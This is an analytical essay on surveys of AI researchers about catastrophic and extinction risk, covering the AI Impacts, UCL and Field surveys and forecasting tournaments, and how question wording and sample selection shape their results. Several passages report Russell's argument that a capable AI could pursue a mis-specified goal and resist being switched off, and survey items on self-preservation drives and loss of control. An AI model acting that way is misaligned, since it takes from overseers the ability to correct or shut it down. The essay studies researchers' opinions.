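The 77, 36 and 3 percent are the shares of researchers who think the risk deserves attention, who think a catastrophe is plausible, and who consider it their greatest worry. They look contradictory if we read all three as the share who are worried about an AI catastrophe. Similarly, an engineer in the town with the old dam might want it inspected every spring, doubt that it could plausibly burst this century, and worry most about lead in the water pipes.

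"Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" is a weak proposition because it includes no minimum probability, cause, or timeframe. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand could easily accept it, since a small chance of a very large harm may still deserve some attention.

The sentence about nuclear war is harder to agree with because it specifies the size of the catastrophe, a deadline and a cause. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that they would have agreed with a less extreme wording, and the researchers concluded that 36 percent understates how many are seriously concerned about harm from AI. Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI's help may also reject the sentence because it refers to "decisions" made by AI systems.

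A researcher can accept that a catastrophe is plausible without expecting or fearing one. Improve the News' *Survey* nevertheless reported the result under a headline saying that 36 percent of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe.

The 3 percent figure comes from a question that asked for only one worry. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the team that ran the survey, answers, "Our survey suggests not". That doesn't follow, because researchers can be very concerned about a harm that few of them rank first. Only 9 percent of the same researchers named misinformation, yet disinformation was among the three harms they ticked most often when they could choose several from a list. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The 3 percent figure therefore doesn't measure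 how many researchers are concerned about extinction.

O’Donovan and colleagues read 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, giving some answers two or three labels. The answers were so varied that no worry could have scored very high, and the average category got less than 3 percent. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and the effect on jobs at 7.1. Existential risk, at 3.4 percent, was slightly above average.

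The result also depends on how the coders grouped the answers. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI systems will not follow human values or stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0 percent, and "disempowerment" had another 1.0 percent. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4 percent, about the same as misinformation. The total could be lower because one answer could count in more than one category. Including the vaguer categories "advanced AI" and "safety" raises the maximum to 12 percent.

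But the coders divided other worries in the same way. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However we group the categories, only a small minority of researchers in 2024 worried mainly about loss of control or human extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Among researchers who agreed that AGI is inevitable, about 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of the others.

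The 87 percent who said that benefits outweigh or balance risks may still think the risks are large. Only 9 percent thought the risks were greater than the benefits, compared with 28 percent in a survey of the British public, but these figures don't show how large respondents thought either was. Someone who expects AI to cure most cancers and also sees a serious chance of disaster could truthfully say that the two balance, as could someone who expects small benefits and small risks. In a different survey, Bao and colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists about risks and benefits separately. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 41 percent of those scientists saw both as high, twice the share with a mainly positive view.

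### Which harms deserve concern?

AI Impacts also asked about attention in its 2023 survey, which is better known for its question about extinction. It described eleven scenarios and asked whether each deserved no concern, a little, substantial or extreme concern. These five drew the most:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as fake videos | 86% |
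| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Most of these scenarios involve people deliberately misusing AI. The list also included powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, which many safety researchers fear most, but that scenario wasn't in the top five. More than 30 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about each of the eleven scenarios.

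Unlike the UCL team's percentages, these don't trade off against each other, because respondents could express concern about as many scenarios as they liked. They are also more informative than answers to a single question about "danger", because they show what respondents had in mind. A researcher who worries only about fake videos and one who worries only about engineered viruses might both agree that "advanced AI could be dangerous", and they would be counted together in a headline about experts' fears of AI.

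The survey included separate questions about an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Russell argues that a very capable system may pursue the goal we give it in ways we would hate, because the goal leaves out things we care about. It would also have reason to prevent us from switching it off, since it can't achieve its goal once it is off. This is a version of the *alignment problem*. Among respondents, 41 percent called it a very important problem and another 13 percent called it one of the most important in the field, for a total of 54 percent. A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI.

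Respondents did not generally think that working on the dangers of advanced AI today was more valuable than working on other problems. The same gap between thinking a problem deserves attention and ranking it above others appears again, this time among people answering the same survey. Someone can believe a problem is important and still think researchers should work on it later, when they know what the dangerous systems will look like.

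Seventy percent of respondents in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, up from about half in AI Impacts' first survey in 2016. The survey defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI instead of making it more capable. A researcher who wanted better tests for racial bias in hiring software could therefore agree without worrying about extinction. The proposition's strength also depends on the date, because it compares the priority researchers want with the priority at the time. If spending on safety has grown since 2023, a researcher could have said yes then and no today without changing their opinion of the danger.

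### Concerned, but tired of hearing about it

Field asked people to rate nine statements on a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most came from interviews in which AI researchers explained their objections to arguments about catastrophic risk. The table shows the share of people who agreed or strongly agreed with the statements most directly about danger.

| Statement | Share agreeing |
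|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% |

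If the same people rated both statements, at least 20 percent of the group must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them, since 77 and 43 percent add up to 120. These views are compatible. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. Someone who puts it at 5 percent may well think that Yampolskiy exaggerates and that the problem still needs work.

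The overlap with "too far away to be worth worrying about" is harder to explain. By the same arithmetic, at least 19 percent accepted both that statement and the one about being concerned. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an AI system failing in a power grid. Field defined AGI for this survey as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, and much less capable systems can do serious damage. Or perhaps some people agree with most statements that sound reasonable, a well-known problem with questionnaires of this kind.

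Safety specialists and other researchers were much closer on the weaker proposition, that researchers should be concerned. On a scale where 5 means "strongly agree", safety researchers averaged 4.7, academics 4.0 and people in industry 3.7. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the averages were 1.6, 3.3 and 3.6. The gap between safety researchers and people in industry was about one point on the first statement and two on the second.

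Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the group, so they can't account for the 77 percent who agreed. Even if all of them agreed, about 74 percent of the rest did too. The low response rate is a bigger worry, because people interested in AI safety are probably more willing than others to fill in a questionnaire about it.

### Do the unconcerned know less about the arguments?

Field found that the participants who were least concerned also knew the least about AI safety concepts, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. If so, the views of the 43 percent who think the risks are overstated should count for less, much as a climate survey gives less weight to scientists who have never worked on climate.

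The survey asked how well people knew four terms from safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Another was *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Sixty-three percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, but according to the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

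People who knew these terms were less likely to think the risks were easy to manage. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23. Familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion.

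People who had never heard of instrumental convergence were about as likely as anyone else to agree with the statement that had the most support, that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The correlation between familiarity and agreement was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size. Those unfamiliar with the concept did differ from the rest on whether the risks are exaggerated and whether an off switch would work.

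Even where there is a correlation, the survey can't show that learning about AI safety makes people more concerned. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about safety, and some make it their career. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study. A few people who knew all the terms and rejected all the sceptical statements could produce a weak correlation by themselves, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. Recalculating the correlations without the safety researchers would show how much they affect the results.

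Knowing the vocabulary isn't the same as knowing the arguments. Half of the participants agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though most of them barely knew that term. Knowing the vocabulary also doesn't make someone right, since astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do and have more faith in horoscopes. Sceptics could make a similar argument about the most concerned participants, who were slightly less familiar with standard concepts in machine learning.

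An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether people were unconcerned because they hadn't seen the arguments that AI could be dangerous. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt from Russell on the alignment problem, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants' concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects.

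This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. A better test would give several hundred researchers a few hours with the strongest arguments on both sides and ask for their views again some months later.

### Should surveys ask researchers for predictions?

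O'Donovan and colleagues object to the kind of question that made the AI Impacts survey famous, which asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. They say that asking it treats researchers as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks might be. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

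The objection about knowledge is serious. Climate scientists made a similar point when journalists asked them to forecast warming, because so much depends on what governments do. A specialist in image recognition has no special training in how armies, companies or voters will respond to more powerful AI. But a survey that leaves out the numbers still has this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether the benefits of AI will outweigh its risks, and the answer to that also depends on the future.

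It is less clear that asking for probabilities hides disagreement. A researcher who answers 0 and another who answers 50 percent have openly disagreed, although a headline that gives only the median will hide it. A question that allows only one worry hides more, because it doesn't record researchers' views on anything else. AI Impacts left some room for other ideas of risk by including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule among its scenarios. But a researcher concerned mainly about AI hype, as were 5 percent of the UCL team's respondents, would have struggled to say so in a list of possible disasters.

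Wording may also affect who replies. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate concern.

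AI Impacts says it didn't pick people for their views, but tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at one of the six venues. It also says it tried to keep the topic from influencing who took part, by revealing little about the content in the invitation and by offering $50 to people with no particular interest in the subject. These precautions are sensible, but they can't stop someone from opening the survey, disliking the questions and closing it again, as Dietterich did.

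The critics' survey is no stronger on this point. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from researchers who had written AI papers on a public archive, and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent is based on the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 of those, or 4.3 percent of the people invited. Researchers who care about the social effects of technology may also be the most likely to answer a questionnaire from a centre for responsible innovation. The centre's sample is larger than that of AI Impacts, but a larger sample doesn't correct for differences between those who reply and those who don't.

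The two teams have such different outlooks that their agreement on some findings is reassuring. In both surveys, misinformation ranks at or near the top of researchers' concerns, and researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. Neither team, least of all AI Impacts, had an obvious reason to design its questions to produce these results.

### Slowing or stopping

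Opinions about what to do may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. The article's summary doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the wording of the question, and both could make a large difference.

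"Slowing or stopping" is a weaker proposition than either "slowing" or "stopping", because anyone who accepts one of them also accepts "slowing or stopping". A majority in favor of it could consist almost entirely of people who want somewhat longer tests before each release, or it could include many who want a ban. It also matters whether the question was about one country or the whole world, since a researcher might support an international slowdown but oppose one that leaves rivals free to continue.

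Support for slowing AI development, like support for a carbon tax, doesn't have to come from fear of a catastrophe. A researcher might want a slowdown because they worry about unemployment, and one who fears extinction might oppose it because they think less careful developers would take the lead.

Earlier surveys included questions that sound similar. Field asked when we should build AGI, and 42 percent answered "eventually, but not soon", 28 percent wanted it soon but not as fast as possible, 23 percent wanted it as fast as possible, and 7 percent said never. In an AAAI survey of 475 people, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 77 percent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

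Field asked when to build a system that didn't exist, and a person who answered "eventually, but not soon" may have been content with the pace of research at the time. The difference between Field's 49 percent and the new majority therefore doesn't show that support for a slowdown has grown slightly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, requires similar caution because it calls for the tools to slow automated AI research deliberately but doesn't call for slowing it now.

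## Do AI researchers agree on a probability of extinction?

In January 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure is a median from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, in which answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The ten engineers who estimated the risk to the town's dam also had a median of 5 percent, with answers ranging from 0 to 60 percent.

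### What AI Impacts asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports replies from 2,778 people, nearly all of whom answered two questions that mention extinction.

Everyone surveyed received the impact question. They were to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2,704 people who answered gave "extremely bad" a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent.

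At the end of the survey, each participant also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording. In all three, participants estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which we call an *extinction-level outcome*.

| Question | What would cause the outcome, and when | Replies | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
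|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In one place the paper describes the last column as the share answering "greater than 10%". That can't be right for the loss-of-control question, because more than half of a group can't answer above its own median. A chart in the appendix has the correct label, "10% or higher".

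Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the survey, objects that some questions asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. The objection is reasonable for the impact question, since a headline is likely to drop the assumption. But the three extinction questions don't include that assumption, and respondents gave higher answers to them.

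### How quickly agreement falls

For the impact question, Grace and colleagues report the share of respondents who answered at least 5 percent and the share who answered at least 10 percent (exceedance shares). The other figures in the table are limits that follow from the published averages and percentiles. The limits for the broad question use Kauk's (2026) reanalysis of the survey data, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which finds that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

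| Threshold | Impact question: "extremely bad" outcome | Broad question: extinction-level outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | at least 64% | at most 95% |
| 5% | 58% | at least 50% |
| 10% | 38% | 47% |
| 50% | at most 12% | at most 29% |
| 70% | at most 8% | at least 5% |

The limit of 12 percent, for example, comes from the mean. Suppose a share *s* of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 50 percent. Another 0.38 − *s* gave it at least 10 percent, and a further 0.20 gave it at least 5 percent. The mean must then be at least 50*s* + 10(0.38 − *s*) + 5(0.20), or 4.8 + 40*s*. The published mean is 9 percent, which may have been rounded down from as much as 9.5, so *s* can't be much more than 0.12.

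Far fewer than 90 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 5 percent, the lowest threshold that Grace and colleagues report. Agreement could reach 90 percent only at a lower threshold, if at all. For nine in ten to accept "at least 1 percent" on the impact question, about three-quarters of the people who answered below 5 must have answered between 1 and 5. That is possible, but AI Impacts mentions "a lot of" answers of 0 and 1 percent, and suspects that many of these people meant a tiny fraction of a percent. Someone who would be alarmed by a chance of one in a thousand might still find a consensus in the data, but someone alarmed only at 5 or 10 percent will not.

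There is more agreement that disaster is not the most likely result. At least 88 percent of respondents to the impact question gave an "extremely bad" outcome less than a 50 percent chance, and 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Still, 48 percent of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. As with the dam, a newspaper could describe the same group as alarmed or hopeful.

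The answers varied less between groups of researchers than within them. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5 percent among researchers in both universities and industry. It was 10 percent among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5 percent among those who took it in Europe or North America. On the impact question, 56 percent of researchers with more than 10,000 citations gave a probability of at least 5 percent, close to the figure for all respondents. So did 48 percent of people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more.

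The share of surveyed researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, although the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2022 survey was much smaller and covered two conferences instead of six venues, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the original and added venues.

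These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon", and Kauk was still using the 2023 data in November.

Kauk also put the broad question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. About a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably reproducing an average of what people have written. Anyone who asks several chatbots about the risk may therefore conclude that there is a consensus, which, as Kauk points out, doesn't exist among people.

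### A higher answer to a narrower question

Extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances. The outcome in the loss-of-control question therefore can't be more probable than the outcome in the broad question. Yet the median answer was 10 percent for the loss-of-control question and 5 percent for the broad one.

The medians exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent when the share answering at least 10 percent passes one half. That share was 47 percent for the broad question and 51 percent for the narrow one. Two random groups of this size would differ by four points about one time in ten even if the wording had no effect.

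Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The means differ by 3.2 points, and if the answers to both questions had about the same spread, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. The 2022 survey also found medians of 5 and 10 percent for these two questions.

No respondent was inconsistent, because each saw only one of the questions. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning the Soviet invasion did for the forecasters in Istanbul. Some respondents may have taken the inability for granted and estimated only what would follow from it. Others may have thought of the next few years' products when they read "AI advances" and of something much more powerful when they read "advanced AI systems". The survey can't separate these explanations.

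One participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The loss-of-control question does describe a mechanism in general terms, and it received the highest answers of the three. More specific questions might be better, but they wouldn't necessarily produce lower numbers.

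The 100-year question adds a deadline to the broad question, so its probability should be no higher, and both its mean answer and the share of respondents who answered at least 10 percent were in fact lower.

The impact question produced a puzzlingly low mean of 9 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes, compared with 14 to 19 percent for the extinction questions. "Extremely bad" should include nearly all extinction-level outcomes, and respondents could assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. This time the same people answered both kinds of question. A few may have expected a catastrophe from AI that falls short of high-level machine intelligence, or may have regarded a permanent loss of power as merely "on balance bad". The format may also have mattered, since respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes and could raise the worst only by lowering others. Depending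 on the question, 38 to 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of something like extinction.

### Who gets asked

The answer depends even more on who is asked. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. The others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. In February 2026, a survey went to people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, and 59 of them agreed to publish their answers.

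| Group | Year | Outcome | Median | Share answering at least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | under half |
| 29 AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | under half |
| 15 experts on existential risk in general | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 4.75% | under half |
| 655 AI authors | 2023 | AI causes an extinction-level outcome within 100 years | 5% | at least half |
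| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 100% |

The safety leaders' median is about 66 times that of the superforecasters. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since the tournament question covered only extinction, while the summit survey question also covered disempowerment and didn't limit the cause to AI. The two sets of estimates also date from different years, and AI progressed a great deal between 2022 and 2026.

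Selection probably accounts for much of the rest. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to spend a career trying to prevent it, so a meeting of people who have will contain few sceptics. The lowest answer at the summit was 5 percent, so everyone there agreed that the chance is at least 5 percent, a proposition that the median superforecaster rejects. But even the leaders didn't agree on a high probability. A quarter answered 14 percent or less, a quarter answered 50 percent or more, and the highest answer was 95 percent.

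Critics of climate surveys also argue that doubters stay out of the field. The argument is stronger for AI risk, because few people would work on preventing AI from causing extinction if they thought it couldn't happen. People become climate scientists for many reasons, such as an interest in oceans or clouds, and most of them would have work to do even if the planet were not warming.

The tournament's experts were a selected group too. About 42 percent of them had attended effective altruism meetings, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. The tournament also had few AI experts, so their median estimate of 3 percent is uncertain. Grace and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 percent.

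AI Impacts surveyed authors regardless of their views, so its sample has less of this problem. The *FAQ* reports that participants who had thought "very little" or only "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5 percent on the extinction questions, the same as everyone else, so strong prior interest in the subject can't explain the median. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal had a median of 9 percent, but as in Field's survey, they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

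But surveys of similar populations can get different answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 authors from two of the same conferences, which found a median probability of 2 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes.

The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave median probabilities of extinction from AI that differ by a factor of eight, and neither debate nor track records have shown which group to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups had four months of discussion and rewards for sharing their best arguments, but that "neither side materially moved the other's views". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that they did about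 equally well overall.

Disagreement within each group was even larger. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' estimates ranged from roughly one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two much lower answers.

### Two outcomes in one number

An extinction-level outcome can mean either that everybody is dead or that people are alive but have permanently lost control over what happens to them. AI Impacts combined the two to cover every scenario that would effectively be the end of humanity.

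The *FAQ* lists this among the survey's main limitations. It isn't clear how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, though some evidence suggests it was a small part. Several respondents commented on other disasters, and AI researchers seem to voice concern about other harms more often than about extinction. Using only "extinction" in the headline will mislead readers.

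Extinction can be no more likely than the combined outcome. A researcher who gives the combined outcome a probability of 8 percent and thinks a quarter of those futures end in extinction puts extinction at 2 percent. That researcher accepts "at least 5 percent" for the combined outcome but rejects it for extinction. One of the safety leaders at the 2026 summit wrote that extinction was less than 10 percent likely but that there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

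The leaders also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One didn't count a future in which AI systems run the world but human preferences still have a major influence on it. Another asked how much control most people have over their lives even today. Two people who expect the same future may therefore give very different probabilities if only one of them calls it disempowerment.

### Five percent, or one in 15 million

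The Forecasting Research Institute also ran an experiment on how to ask for small probabilities. One group of American college graduates gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median was 5 percent. Another group gave it in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

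This makes it hard to know what the AI researchers' 5 percent means. If they too would have written "1 in 15 million" on a different form, we would learn almost nothing from the survey about how probable they think extinction is.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that people who answer 5 percent really mean less than 1 percent. A person who believes that the chance is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. The claim also doesn't explain why many people answered 10 or 50 percent. It would be strange if their answers were all confused, and just as strange if they were sincere while almost nobody sincerely believed in a figure near 5 percent. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one experiment with this result. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have probably come across other small probabilities while doing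 so, give similar or higher figures.

The point about whole numbers is the weakest of these, because the graduates who answered in percentages didn't choose 0 or 1 either. Their median was 5 percent, the same as the researchers'. The point about the rest of the distribution is better. It suggests that many researchers see a substantial risk, although it can't establish that any particular person's 5 percent is a settled belief.

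The experiment also changed both the format and the examples. The lightning example may have lowered the second group's answers, in which case "1 in 15 million" is no more trustworthy than 5 percent. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers discussed repeating the experiment with more common events, such as the 1-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. AI researchers are also used to numbers, but only about a tenth of the 2023 participants said they had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

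### A forecast of other people's answers

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of more than 300 AI experts, who answer questions about AI progress every month. One of its first results shows how easily people can misread a percentage as the probability of something else, though the panel doesn't bear directly on extinction.

The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms every human software engineer. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

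An expert's prediction of the share of a panel that will choose "rapid" can differ from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. An expert who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but who expects 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid", should answer 23 percent. So should an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely and expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't, should answer 34 percent, which is the average of those shares weighted by the probability of each case (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20).

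After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report and now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". Some experts probably misread the question in the same way, and at least one has said that he did, so correcting the report can't fix the answers.

The institute had good reason to ask its question indirectly. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute will be able to score the forecasts by counting votes. Forecasts of extinction can't be scored even this way, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

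### Do these probabilities mean anything?

The engineers who estimated the dam's chance of failing could use records of older dams and measurements of the concrete. AI researchers have no such records for systems powerful enough to end humanity. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a count of deaths caused by AI so far would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction. But that estimate would apply to today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

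Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe such probabilities as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They grant that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, which is also possible. Their objection applies to forecasts of rare, unique or distant events whose outcome depends on more than physics.

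Dietterich doubts that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis" before giving a number, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their predictions. A researcher who spent a minute on the question counts as much as one who spent a year.

AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing, because policy decisions are already "big bets on guesses about the future". A government that decides to speed up or regulate a technology is implicitly estimating the benefits and harms. AI Impacts thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It also argues that the survey refutes the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

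The survey does refute that claim, even if every probability in it is wrong, because the claim is about what researchers believe. AI Impacts is also right that governments can't avoid betting. If the probabilities are too unreliable to justify restrictions on AI, they also can't justify confidence that restrictions are unnecessary.

The median of a survey is not necessarily a good guess. Averaging many guesses works well when their errors are independent, because the high and low errors cancel out. If most researchers have absorbed the same few arguments and headlines, their errors will tend to be in the same direction. The 2023 invitation included links to earlier surveys, where the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5 percent. But copying can't fully explain the result, since the first survey in 2016 had the same median before there was a well-known figure to copy.

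In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends putting probabilities on such events. One advantage of stating beliefs as numbers is that we can later see whose predictions came true. This is a strong argument for forecasting the next few years of AI progress, but a much weaker one for forecasting extinction, where the closest available test is accuracy on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, that test didn't favour either side.

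Researchers disagree less in practice than they appear to. AI Impacts says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates, and that the best response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problem rather than acting on the exact numbers. Dietterich, who refused to give a number, wants funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

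## Is agreement on a weak statement worth having?

Dietterich and AI Impacts disagree about the survey, but both could sign a statement asking for more research on the risks of AI. Several public statements about AI are similarly weak, so people who expect very different futures can sign them. The lists of names are longer as a result, but readers learn less from them about what any signer expects.

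### What the signers accepted

In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Its signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

This is a response claim, and it is harder to accept than "AI could cause human extinction". Someone may grant that AI could do so and still think the chance too remote to deserve the world's attention. But the signers gave no probability, date or cause. Researchers can sign whether they fear terrorists with an AI-designed virus or AI systems that escape human control. A signer may also think that nuclear war deserves ten times as much money, since "alongside" doesn't mean "equal to". The signers didn't agree on a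 remedy either, so the head of an AI company could sign while believing that the safest course is for careful companies to build the technology first.

A survey at Harvard shows how little agreement with the sentence reveals about the probability people assign to extinction. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 people who completed both questionnaires agreed with the sentence, but only 57 percent put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 40 percent or more, assuming that AI companies go ahead largely unimpeded. At least 36 percent of the group therefore agreed with the sentence but gave a probability below 40 percent.

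People who go to a talk with that title are unusually worried about AI. Kestin and Soares cite two other polls with the same wording. In 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed, and in 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did, so leaving out the probability doesn't guarantee agreement.

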